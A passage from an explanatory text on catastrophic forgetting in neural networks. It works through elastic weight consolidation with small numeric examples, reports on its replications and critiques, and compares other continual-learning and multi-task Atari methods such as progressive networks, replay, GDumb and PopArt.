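In the two-weight network described earlier, training on A (input (1, 0), target 1) leaves the weights at (1, 0). Plain training on B (input (1, 1), target 0) then halves the answer on A. For a network this simple, F_i is just the square of the i-th input. A's input is (1, 0), so F = (1, 0), meaning that w1 matters to A and w2 does not. With λ = 1, the EWC loss is

½(w1 + w2)² + ½(w1 − 1)²

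Both terms are zero at (1, −1) and nowhere else, so for any positive λ, EWC finds the weights that solve both tasks. An equal penalty on both weights, also with λ = 1, gives (2/3, −1/3), which solves neither task.

EWC does so well here because task A depends on only one weight, so using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix discards no information. Suppose instead that task A has input (1, 1) and target 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). Task B has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the weights (1, 0) would solve both tasks.

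Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 1, so w1 could rise by 0.5 and w2 fall by 0.5 without any harm. The off-diagonal entries of the Fisher table contain this information, but EWC discards them. The diagonal is (1, 1), which makes both weights look equally important, and the loss with λ = 1 is

½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w1 − 0.5)² + ½(w2 − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.75, 0.5), so A's answer is 1.25 and B's is 0.75. Tuning λ only shifts error between the two tasks, because the error on A is 0.5/(1 + λ) and the error on B is 0.5λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 0.5.

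| Example | Training on B | Weights | Answer on A | Answer on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (targets 1 and 0) | Plain | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Equal penalty, λ = 1 | (2/3, −1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| | EWC, λ = 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Second (targets 1 and 1) | Plain | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| | EWC, λ = 1 | (0.75, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| | Full Fisher table, λ = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Weights in real networks interact heavily, so the second example is probably more typical. Later researchers accounted for interactions between weights in the same layer and got over 90% accuracy across a sequence of 50 scrambled-digit tasks, substantially better than related methods.

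### Scrambled digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, making 20 passes through each task's data without returning to earlier data. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second, and forgot more of it as training went on. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. Of the three methods, only EWC let the network learn the second task well while still performing well on the first.

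The researchers also compared EWC with dropout on a longer sequence of tasks, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method. Earlier work had achieved reasonable results on at most two scrambled versions. Dropout performed poorly as the number of tasks grew, while EWC's error rose only modestly.

A network could pass this test by setting aside separate weights for each task, but it would then lose the benefits of sharing them. To check whether this happened, Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how far the Fisher values of two tasks overlapped in each layer of a deeper network. When the tasks differed only in a scrambled 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, the network used similar weights for both tasks in every layer. When almost the whole image was scrambled, it used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. That makes sense,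 because the scrambled images look nothing alike but the ten possible answers are the same.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at the Swiss university EPFL, repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. EWC again forgot less than plain training or a penalty applied equally to all weights, but they could not fully match the original accuracy. They give their own tuning and limited computing power as possible reasons. They also raise the possibility of "undisclosed training tricks", but their only evidence is the near-perfect original scores. Over ten scrambled tasks, EWC had a clear advantage only on the first. Its advantage covered more tasks when the digits were instead rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, which the plain network retained less well.

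Loke and colleagues also ran into two practical difficulties in their replication. The original comparison with dropout stopped training on a task once the error on held-out images from all tasks so far had kept rising. In the replication, forgetting triggered this rule, and most tasks got only about two effective passes through the data, so Loke and colleagues ran a further test with ten fixed passes. Very large values of λ also sometimes made training diverge. This is to be expected, because with step size η, the penalty alone multiplies a weight's distance from its old value by 1 − ηλF_i at each step. If ηλF_i is above 2, the weight overshoots by more every time.

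### Ten Atari games

The Atari experiment was a much harder test, since the agent had to learn each game from the screen and the score. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten games at random from a pool of 19. DeepMind's standard Atari network could learn to play any game in the pool at human level within 50 million frames if it trained on that game alone. The agent played the games in random order, each for a long stretch, and returned to the same games several times. At intervals, the researchers tested it on all ten without letting it learn from the tests. They repeated this with ten different sets of games and four random starts for each set.

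Kirkpatrick and colleagues rescaled the score on each of the ten games so that random play was 0 and a human reference player was 1, capped it at 1, and added up the results. The maximum total was therefore 10, and an agent could not make up for forgotten games by being superhuman at one. The agent learned several games with EWC, but without it the total stayed below 1 and the agent never learned to play more than one. They plotted the EWC total as a curve and did not state a figure in the text. In the version of the chart in their blog post, *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2017), the total climbs steadily over some 500 million frames.

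The penalty was only one part of the system. The agent also had these aids:

- It worked out which game it was playing, using a simple statistical model of the screen for each game and adding a new model when none of the old ones fitted.
- It kept a separate store of recent experience for each game it recognised, and replayed that experience while learning the game.
- Every layer had some gains and biases (numbers that scale and shift a unit's output) that belonged to one game only, so other games could not overwrite them.
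- EWC began to protect a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it, or about 93 hours of play at 60 frames a second.
- The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one.

These aids do not seem to explain the result. The comparison agent still forgot, and its label in the chart, "no penalty", suggests that it had the same aids and lacked only EWC. Telling the EWC agent which game it was playing, instead of letting it work this out, brought only a modest improvement.

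The repeated visits limit what the experiment can prove more. Scores with and without EWC began to differ only when the agent returned to protected games. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) describes the field's central challenge as learning tasks in sequence without deliberately revisiting old ones, and notes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues revisited each task several times. The Atari agent therefore shows that a network can build up skills over several rounds of practice, not that it can keep a skill indefinitely after learning it once. The digit experiment, which allowed no return to old data, is the stricter test, though its tasks are much easier.

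EWC also scored lower than ten separate networks would have. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the Fisher values were to blame, and tested them by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. The noise harmed performance less when it was concentrated on weights with low Fisher values than when it was spread evenly, so the values carry some information about importance. But noise confined to weights that, according to the Fisher values, should not have mattered did as much damage as noise concentrated on weights with low values. They concluded that EWC is overconfident that some weights are unimportant.

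Here EWC fails to protect weights that matter, whereas in the second small example it protected a weight that was free to move as long as another moved with it. One likely reason is that the Fisher information describes only the area close to the old solution. If a unit is switched off for all of A's inputs, its incoming weights have a Fisher value of zero, but a large enough change to them could switch the unit on and disturb the answers.

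### The reception

The work got wide coverage when it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2017. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Google's DeepMind overcomes the tricky problem of forgetfulness in AI* (2017), treated the problem as solved, although the article said only that the researchers were getting closer. The Engineer's *DeepMind research brings strong AI one step closer* used "strong AI", an older term for general AI. It explained forgetting by saying that AlphaGo would have to forget Go to learn chess, but nobody had tried EWC on anything of that kind.

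Some reports also credited the agent with an ability that the experiment had not measured. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind's system could now beat a video game using what it had learned from others, and Engadget's *DeepMind AI learns to 'remember' previous knowledge* (2017) described it as applying knowledge from one game to another. The Atari totals measure how many games the agent could play, not whether learning one made the next any easier. EWC did not solve that problem, known as transfer, which Shanahan had raised in The Verge the year before.

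Engadget was more careful about how well the system played. It called the system "a jack of all trades, but a master of none" and reported Kirkpatrick's remark to Wired that a network trained on one game still plays that game better. BrainStation's *DeepMind Advances Artificial Intelligence with Memory-Solving Algorithm* reported the same limitation, but also wrote that the software had learned ten games and performed well on all of them, although the researchers claimed only "several".

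In their blog post, Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that computer programs still could not learn from data adaptively and in real time, but that they had shown forgetting was "not an insurmountable challenge". They hoped the work was a step towards more flexible programs. They were bolder in the paper, so the optimism in the headlines did not start with the headline writers. They titled it "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks", and in the abstract they called their approach "scalable and effective" based on tests with scrambled digits and sets of ten games.

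A single network that retains the ability to play several games refutes the narrowness argument's claim that neural networks must forget, even if it plays each game worse than a specialist network would. This result does not show how many skills a network could accumulate with EWC, and later criticisms of the method mostly concern that question.

### More than two tasks

The derivation covers two tasks, A and B. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed using one penalty to keep the weights close to the solution for A and another to keep them close to the solution for B. Huszár objected that this counts A twice. The weights learned on B already reflect A because they were trained with the penalty for A, so a penalty centred on them includes A's influence, and a separate penalty for A adds it again. Applying the Laplace approximation consistently requires only one penalty, centred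 on the most recent weights, with the importance values of all earlier tasks added together.

An example with a single weight shows the difference. The weight's best values for tasks A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and it is equally important to each task. Joint training would settle on the average, 1. With λ = 1, EWC moves the weight to 0 on A and then to 0.5 on B. When it trains on C with separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5, the weight settles at about 0.83. Huszár's single penalty, centred on 0.5 and twice as strong, gives exactly 1. The separate penalties give A three times as much influence on the result as B, although the two tasks should count equally.

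Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued in a published reply in 2018 that their penalty works in practice. Huszár had already partly allowed for this, noting that a larger λ for later tasks can offset the bias, so someone who tunes λ automatically might never notice it. His criticism therefore does not invalidate the experimental results, but it means the Bayesian derivation does not justify the method as they used it on longer sequences. His version also needs the same amount of storage however many tasks there are, whereas separate penalties require storing another set of old weights and importance values for every task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had criticised replay for this kind of growth in storage.

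With either version, the network gradually loses its ability to learn as tasks accumulate, because importance values are never negative and adding more of them can only constrain the weights further. Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined this in the journal version of their paper, using a simple network with 1,000 weights that had to memorise random patterns one after another. With plain gradient descent, the memory of the first pattern faded slowly until the number of patterns approached the number of weights, and then exponentially. With EWC it kept fading slowly, and the network retained more patterns in total when the number of patterns was near the number of weights.

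Beyond that point, EWC did worse than plain gradient descent, which overwrites old patterns but retains recent ones. EWC protects old and new patterns about equally, so they all become too faint to recover at about the same time, and the network cannot store new ones either. Physicists call this failure, which also occurs in other memory models, the blackout catastrophe. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that they had not seen it in their more realistic experiments, probably because those networks were well below capacity. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but a system that keeps learning indefinitely would eventually reach its capacity unless it could also forget some of what it had learned.

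People who have applied EWC since then report similar trouble. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* tried several methods for recognising fraudulent websites. It found it hard to maintain high performance on old tasks as they accumulated, and attributed this to saturated weights. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review of continual learning for environmental sensors, says that EWC and similar methods need no stored data, which suits small devices. But it adds that they break down as the tasks become less compatible and need careful tuning to avoid both forgetting and rigidity.

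### Telling old classes from new ones

Scrambled digits are an easier test in one respect, because every task has the same ten answers. In later tests, a network learned to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and then had to name any digit without being told which pair it came from. This meant distinguishing a 0 from a 2, for example, without having seen the two in the same stretch of training. A network trained with EWC got about 20% of the digits right, which was no better than with plain training and about what it would get if it knew only the last pair. It did well when it was told which pair each image came from.

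The Fisher information helps explain the failure. Suppose the network has ten outputs from the start, has just learned 0 and 1, and gives the answer "2" a probability of perhaps 0.001 on every image. The Fisher value for an answer's bias is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer. For "2" this is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 if the network were undecided between two answers. EWC therefore barely penalises changes to the bias for "2", which can rise during training on 2 and 3 with no zeros to push it back down. Afterwards the network classifies zeros as 2 or 3, even if the weights it uses to recognise a 0 have hardly changed.

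Mixing examples of old digits into the new training data would provide the missing comparison between old and new digits. Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed EWC to avoid keeping such examples, but its penalty was a poor substitute for them on this kind of task.

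## What other remedies were tried in the 2010s, and what did each cost?

EWC works with a network of fixed size and stores none of the old data. Researchers who dropped one of these restrictions could prevent more forgetting, but their methods needed extra weights or more storage.

### A new network for every task

Progressive networks, the remedy that Hadsell described to The Verge in 2016, grow with every task. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network on the first task and froze its weights. For the second task they added another network, with random weights of its own, and so on for each later task. They call each of these networks a column. Every layer of a new column receives input from the layer below it and also from the same level of all the older columns:

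h_i⁽ᵏ⁾ = f( W_i⁽ᵏ⁾ h_{i−1}⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ_{j<k} U_i⁽ᵏʲ⁾ h_{i−1}⁽ʲ⁾ )

Here h_i⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activity in layer i of column k, f is the activation function, W holds the column's own weights, and U holds the lateral connections from the older columns. Training on task k changes only the W and U of column k. Because the lateral connections run only from older columns to newer ones, this training cannot change the older columns' outputs, so there is no forgetting.

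Keeping a separate network for each task would also prevent all forgetting, so the lateral connections are useful only if they produce transfer. Rusu and colleagues measured transfer by the average score during training, setting a fresh network that learned only the new game at 100%. On 12 Atari games, a column that could draw on one older column averaged 132%, and one that could draw on three averaged 141%. Fine-tuning a network that already knew another game did about as well, at 133%, but it overwrote the old game. When the older column had random weights, the average was 96%, so the gain came from what the old columns had learned, not the extra size. The medians were lower, at 112% with one older column and 116% with three, so a few games account for much of the benefit. Rusu and colleagues averaged the best 3 of 25 runs, so these results are for well-tuned networks.

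The drawback is the network's size. K columns make K(K − 1)/2 pairs to connect, or 45 pairs for 10 tasks and 1,225 for 50. Rusu and colleagues found that the network used a smaller fraction of its features as they added columns, so pruning might limit the growth, but they left that for later work. Someone also has to specify the task so that the network uses the right column.

### Two networks of fixed size

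Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, kept the lateral connections but stopped the growth. Their system has only two networks, an active column and a knowledge base, and it alternates between two phases. In the progress phase, the active column learns the new task without any penalty and draws on the frozen knowledge base through lateral connections. In the compress phase, the active column is frozen and the knowledge base learns to reproduce its outputs, a technique called distillation. The knowledge base minimises

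average KL(active column ‖ knowledge base) + ½ Σ_i γF_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

The first term measures how far the two networks' output probabilities differ on the new task. The second is the single EWC penalty that Huszár proposed, with an added factor γ slightly below 1. After each task, the new total of importance values is γ times the old total plus that task's values. With γ = 0.99, which Schwarz and colleagues used for a sequence of 50 tasks, the first task's values still count for about 61% after 49 more. The penalty therefore protects old tasks less over time, which gradually frees weights for new ones. The original EWC has no way to free weights when the network fills up.

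In the Atari experiments, EWC reduced the network's ability to learn new games. Schwarz and colleagues trained on one to five games and then measured how well the system learned another. The active column reached 125% to 129% of the score of a network trained on that game alone, if they reset its weights before each game. A network with EWC reached only 50% to 55%. However, they measured the active column's score before the compress phase, in which some of the skill may be lost. In a fuller test, the system trained on each of six games five times, for 50 million frames each time. The knowledge base did much better than the alternatives on several games and about the same or slightly worse on the others.

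The methods' drawbacks are easier to compare over a longer sequence of tasks. Schwarz and colleagues treated each of 50 alphabets of handwritten characters as a task and tested each method on all 50 at the end.

| Method | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5,680,000 |
| Progressive networks | 86.5% | – | 108,000,000 |
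| Plain sequential training | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11,100,000 |
| EWC with one fading penalty | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3% | 82.8% | 659,000 |

Progressive networks needed 19 times as many parameters as 50 separate networks, one for each alphabet, and still scored slightly lower because learning earlier alphabets did not improve final accuracy on later ones. Progress & Compress needed about a ninth as many parameters as the separate networks but was 18 points less accurate after one pass through the alphabets. Its advantage over EWC with a fading penalty was negligible until training returned to the alphabets. The original EWC, which kept a separate penalty for every task, used more parameters than the separate networks.

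### Keeping the old data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, which makes sequential training more like joint training. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) thought that researchers had largely overlooked replay as a remedy for forgetting in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Agents often stored and replayed their experience, but mostly to learn a single task from less data.

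They first checked whether their three tasks, set in 3D mazes, were compatible at all. Two tasks can conflict even if a network trains on both together, as with learning to drive on the left and on the right. A single network that trained on all three tasks at once scored 100% to 111% of what separate networks scored, so there was no conflict. A network that trained on the same tasks in turn, for the same total time, scored only 55% to 62%. The whole loss therefore came from the order of training. (These scores are averages over the whole of training, so they include the periods when a skill was missing.)

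Rolnick and colleagues' method, CLEAR, trains on equal amounts of new and stored experience. An older version of the network chose the stored actions, with different probabilities, so CLEAR weights each one by the ratio π/μ, up to a maximum. Here π is the probability that the current network would choose the action, and μ is the probability that the older one gave it. For example, if π is 0.2 and μ is 0.4, the action gets half weight. CLEAR also penalises the network for moving away from the action probabilities and predictions of future reward recorded with the stored experience. They call this behavioural cloning, and without it the scores were somewhat lower on all three tasks.

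A network that learned the tasks in turn with CLEAR scored 91% to 107% of what separate networks did. CLEAR also didn't require marking where one task ended and the next began. On the Atari sequence from the Progress & Compress experiments, it did slightly better than that method and much better than EWC.

Replay could slow new learning, because a new task makes up a smaller share of the stored experience as the store grows. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by inserting a fourth task at different points in the sequence. An agent trained only on stored experience did worse on the fourth task the later it appeared, but standard CLEAR, which used half fresh data, learned it equally well at every point.

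Replay's obvious drawback is storage, which was why Kirkpatrick and colleagues had rejected it. CLEAR's standard store held 450 million of the 900 million frames on which the agent trained. At the resolution that Schwarz and colleagues used for Atari (84 by 84 pixels in three colours), that could take up to about 9.5 terabytes uncompressed. But a store of 5 million frames, or about 106 gigabytes, worked nearly as well. CLEAR gave each stretch of experience a random number and kept those with the highest numbers, so the store remained an even sample of everything so far. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' objection was therefore too strong for a few tasks. But CLEAR was tested on only three, which cannot show how small the store could be for hundreds, and with the smallest store the agent already forgot some of what it had learned.

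Another option is to train a second network to generate imitations of the old data. This removes the need to store the data, but Schwarz and colleagues point out that the generator can forget too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that both kinds of replay protect only what the stored or generated examples preserve. Replay of stored data is still used, including for language models, as in Lu, He and colleagues' *MSSR* (2026).

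### Does the network know which task it faces?

By the end of the decade there were many remedies, and their sponsors were optimistic. In DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), Siegelmann predicted that fixed systems would "quickly give way" to ones that learn in the field. Her programme also helped fund a comparison that had less encouraging results.

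In that comparison, van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, observed that many methods claimed the best results, and that some did well in one study and failed badly in another. Much of the disagreement came from what the network had to do when tested. Take the network that learned the digits in pairs, from 0 and 1 up to 8 and 9. There are three ways to test it:

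- **Task-incremental:** the network is told which pair the image comes from and chooses between the two digits.
- **Domain-incremental:** it is not told the pair, but only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd.
- **Class-incremental:** it has to name the digit, from 0 to 9, without any hint.

EWC scored 98.6% in the first setting, 64.0% in the second and 20% in the third. Replay with generated images scored 99.5%, 95.7% and 90.8%. In the third setting, replay beat every method that relied on protecting weights, even when it stored only one image of each digit. EWC had become known for its results on scrambled digits, which fit most naturally in the second setting, and it scored 94.3% on them there. When the network also had to identify which scrambling had been applied, EWC's score dropped to 25.0%.

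Even EWC's good scores somewhat overstated how well it worked. Van de Ven and Tolias had to set its penalty several orders of magnitude higher than usual to get 98.6%, and they chose that value by testing on all the tasks. A system that learns its tasks one at a time could not do this, because it would have to choose the value before seeing the later tasks. Van de Ven and Tolias themselves make this criticism of common practice.

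Digits are also unusually easy to imitate. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) repeated the comparison on small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object. The network learned ten kinds at a time. Its early layers had already been trained on similar photographs and stayed frozen.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
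| Plain sequential training | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Replay of generated images | 71.4% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Replay of stored images | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Separate small networks | 76.8% | – | – |
| Joint training | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

Generated images were now almost useless in the hardest setting, although a variant that generated the network's internal features instead of pixels reached 25.8%. Stored images did much better, but this method kept 100 of the 500 training photographs of each object and still scored 12 points below joint training.

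The results in the first column make many earlier successes less impressive. When the network is given the task label, engineers can split the same number of weights into a separate small network for each task, and van de Ven and colleagues found that most methods did worse than this. They argue that preventing forgetting is trivial in that setting and that the real challenge is to share what the tasks have in common. Progressive networks belong to this setting because they need the task label. Atari games are close to it because their screens are easy to tell apart, so success on Atari is weak evidence that a method would work in the hardest setting.

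### Starting again from a small sample

In *GDumb*, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) tested the field's progress with a method that does not try to preserve what a network has learned. GDumb stores examples as they arrive, up to a fixed limit, and keeps the number per class roughly equal. When the store is full and an example of a new or under-represented class arrives, it replaces a random example from the largest class. When a prediction is needed, GDumb trains a new network from scratch on only the stored examples.

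On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, GDumb scored 61.3% with 1,000 stored images, while the best specialised method in that comparison scored 49.3% with the same number. With 500 stored digits from MNIST, the scores were 91.9% and 87.6%. The specialised methods scored lower even though they had trained on every image in the sequence, whereas GDumb trained a new network on only the stored ones.

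However, the rules of these tests favoured GDumb. The other methods could use each new image only once unless it was stored, while GDumb could train on its stored images many times. In a test on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, methods could train repeatedly on all the data for the current task. GDumb scored 45.2% with 2,000 stored images, well behind the 63.8% of BiC, a method that corrects the network's bias towards recent classes. When the test started with 50 classes and added the rest one at a time, GDumb beat BiC by 58.4% to 47.1%. A small change in the test reversed the ranking, which supports Prabhu and colleagues' complaint that many methods were fitted to particular test conditions.

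*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that GDumb is not a valid continual learning strategy, because it never adapts a network and has to retrain for every new task. That is true, and Prabhu and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem. But retraining on a small store is fast. In their comparison, GDumb took 60 seconds, against 250 for EWC and over 5,000 for one replay method, even though GDumb ran on a slower graphics card. Its main weakness is that it learns only from the stored images. When the store held 200 images instead of 1,000, its score on CIFAR-10 fell to 35.0%.

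*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) took the criticism further, finding that a classifier consistently performed better with fixed, random transformations of the raw pixels than with features that networks had learned from a stream of data.

### The trade that remained

Each remedy reduced forgetting but had a drawback. Progressive networks needed a larger network, replay needed extra storage, and EWC made new tasks harder to learn. Progress & Compress kept the network's size fixed but still allowed some forgetting. Rolnick and colleagues suggested that no single method may be best in every situation. For example, protecting the weights may be better where storage is too expensive. Van de Ven and Tolias point out that privacy rules can also forbid keeping old data.

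A later proof suggests that the trade-off is partly unavoidable. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) showed that, in the worst case, a system that learns a sequence of tasks and retains them all needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Tasks with much in common may need less. The result also assumes that the system goes through the sequence only once. The paper gives a method that needs far less memory if the system can make several passes, with the number of passes growing only as the logarithm of the number of tasks.

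Developers who could gather the data for every task in advance did not have to accept this trade-off. Rolnick and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning researchers often avoided forgetting altogether by using massive computing power to train on all their tasks at once.

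## Could one network play many Atari games?

Training on every task at once avoids forgetting, but learning one task can still interfere with learning another. Researchers tested this mostly on Atari games, starting from DeepMind's 2015 system, which needed a separate network for each game.

### One design, 49 networks

DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, takes the pixels on the screen as input and outputs a Q-value for each possible action. A Q-value is a prediction of the total future reward if the player takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less. The player usually takes the action with the highest value. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games. It scored above 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half of the 49 games. The architecture and settings were the same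 for every game.

The weights were not, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained for one game could not play another well. (The textbook also credits DQN with human-level play on all 49 games, which is too generous given the scores above.)

DQN already mixed old and new data within each game by storing past play and training on random samples of it. Its performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched this replay off. The obvious way to teach one network several games was to store past play from each game and train on all of them.

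In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained one network to play Freeway, Pong and Q\*bert, switching games after every episode. The games shared about 90% of the network's weights, but each had its own small output section, selected by a label for the game. On average, the network reached 83.5% of the scores of separate DQNs trained on each game. In preliminary tests with ten games, a joint DQN did no better than chance on most of them.

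In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) had similar trouble with eight games. Their joint DQN did reasonably well on a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made little or no progress on others, including Breakout and Pong. Giving each game its own upper layers hardly helped.

This was not catastrophic forgetting, because the network kept practising every game. Rusu and colleagues put it down to interference between the games' strategies, differences in the scale of rewards, and the instability of learning Q-values. The instability comes from the target that DQN sets for each prediction:

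r + γ · max Q(next screen, any action)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The Q-value in the target comes from an older copy of the same network, so errors in the predictions feed back into the targets.

### Copying single-game experts

Both groups got around the problem by training an ordinary DQN, the teacher, on each game, then training a new network, the student, to imitate all of the teachers. This method is called distillation, and Progress & Compress later used it to move skills between its two networks.

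Copying the Q-values directly worked badly, partly because their scale differs so much between games. Both groups therefore turned them into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

The probabilities add up to 1 in every game, however many points the game awards. A lower temperature, τ, gives the best action a larger share of the probability. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 0.98. With τ = 1 their probabilities are almost equal, but with τ = 0.01, the value Rusu and colleagues chose, they are about 88% and 12%. Small differences matter in Atari because the best action is often only slightly better than the next. On Breakout, a student that copied raw Q-values got 34% of its teacher's score, while one that copied the probabilities got 95%.

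A student with the same architecture averaged 116.9% of its teachers' scores on the three games where joint DQN training had reached 83.5%. Another student, with four times as many weights as one DQN, learned ten games and averaged 89.3%. Its results ranged from 32% of the teacher's score on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest.

The Actor-Mimic student learned eight games in a network no larger than one DQN. Parisotto and colleagues described it as close to expert level on seven of them, but its average scores were only 59% of the expert's on Crazy Climber and 68% on Space Invaders. It scored 28% on the eighth game, Seaquest, and 288% on Atlantis, where the expert's own results were erratic. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, says that the students in both papers matched or outperformed their teachers, which is true of the three-game student but not of those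 trained on more games.

Another experiment by Rusu and colleagues helps explain how so many games could fit in one network. They distilled single games into smaller networks and found that students with 7% of a DQN's weights matched their teachers on average, while students with 4% reached 84% of their teachers' performance. Training a smaller DQN from scratch was known to give much worse results. They speculated that a DQN needs its size to learn quickly from rare successes, and that the finished strategy fits in a much smaller network.

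### What the 2016 remark covered

These results appeared eleven months before Hadsell told The Verge that networks could not even learn multiple games. She must have known about them, because she co-wrote *Policy Distillation*.

Her remark fairly describes the joint DQN trained on ten games, but it is too strong for the one trained on three, which learned them directly from its own play. The distilled networks could play up to 13 games, in a larger version of Actor-Mimic, but only by learning from teacher networks that had each learned one game.

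The 2015 students trained on all their games together, so their results show that one set of weights can hold many skills, but not that a network can acquire those skills one after another. To add an eleventh game to the ten-game student by the same method, engineers would have had to train it on all eleven teachers together.

### Why some games dominate

The next advance did not use teachers. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) started from IMPALA, an earlier DeepMind system in which many copies of an agent play at the same time and a central learner uses all their experience to update one network. If the copies play different games, this is joint training. IMPALA had reached a median of 59.7% of human level on 57 Atari games.

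The network has two kinds of output. One is the policy, π, which gives the probability of each action. The other is the value, v, which predicts the return G, the discounted sum of future rewards. The updates to the weights are proportional to

(G − v) ∇v for the value and (G − v) ∇log π for the policy

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Both contain the prediction error, G − v, so games with large returns tend to produce large updates. In Crazy Climber the average return rose above 2,500, while in Bowling it never exceeded 15. If the predictions are 10% off in both games, the errors are about 250 and 1.5. All else being equal, Crazy Climber then changes the weights about 170 times as much as Bowling does.

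The effect on the smaller game follows from the dot product used earlier to explain forgetting. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two games' losses. A joint step moves the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂), and the loss on the second game changes by approximately

−η (g₂ · g₂ + g₁ · g₂)

The first term always lowers the loss. The second raises it if the gradients conflict, and it grows with the size of g₁. When the two gradients are equally large, the second term can at most cancel the first, so a small step cannot raise the loss on either game. When g₁ is 170 times as large, the loss on the second game rises as soon as the angle between the gradients exceeds a right angle by about a third of a degree, so the network learns the second game only insofar as its gradient happens to agree with that of the first.

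The usual remedy was to clip rewards so that no single reward counted for more than one point. This changes the agent's goal. If no rewards are negative, the agent maximises how often it scores, regardless of how much each reward is worth. Clipping also leaves games with frequent rewards with too much influence. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a game that gives one point every other step has an average return of 50, while a game that gives one every hundred steps has an average return of 1.

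Engineers also cannot set the scales in advance, because returns grow as the agent improves. A game the agent learns early produces larger returns, and so larger updates, at the expense of games it has not yet learned.

### How PopArt rescales the targets

PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each game. It replaces the error G − v with

(G − μ)/σ − n

where n is the network's prediction on the new scale, so its prediction in ordinary points is σn + μ. If σ is 500 in Crazy Climber and 3 in Bowling, the errors of 250 and 1.5 both become 0.5.

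This creates a new difficulty, because μ and σ keep changing. Suppose they are 100 and 20 and the network outputs 0.5, which means a return of 110. If they change to 110 and 40, the same output means 130, although the network has learned nothing new about the game. PopArt therefore adjusts the weights w and bias b of the final layer whenever the statistics change:

w′ = (σ/σ′) w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

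In the example the output becomes 0, which still means 110. Previous predictions survive the change of scale exactly.

PopArt raised the median score on the 57 games from 59.7% to 110.7% of human level. The difference was much larger when Hessel and colleagues stopped clipping the rewards. The median was then 107.0% with PopArt and 0.3% without it, so the plain agent learned essentially nothing on at least half of the games. PopArt also gave each game its own value output, so they tested an agent with separate outputs but no rescaling. That agent did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from rescaling.

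With a median of 110.7%, almost half the games could still be below human level, perhaps far below. But the agent had no teachers, and its policy received no label identifying the game, so it had to work this out from the screen and the early rewards. It trained on 11.4 billion frames in total, the same number as 57 separate DQNs would have used, and scored better than they did.

Hessel and colleagues acknowledged that such parallel learning is harder outside simulation. A cluster of computers can run 57 games at once, but a single robot cannot practise 57 jobs at the same time. The researchers suggested adapting EWC to joint training as another way to reduce interference.

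### Learning from recorded play

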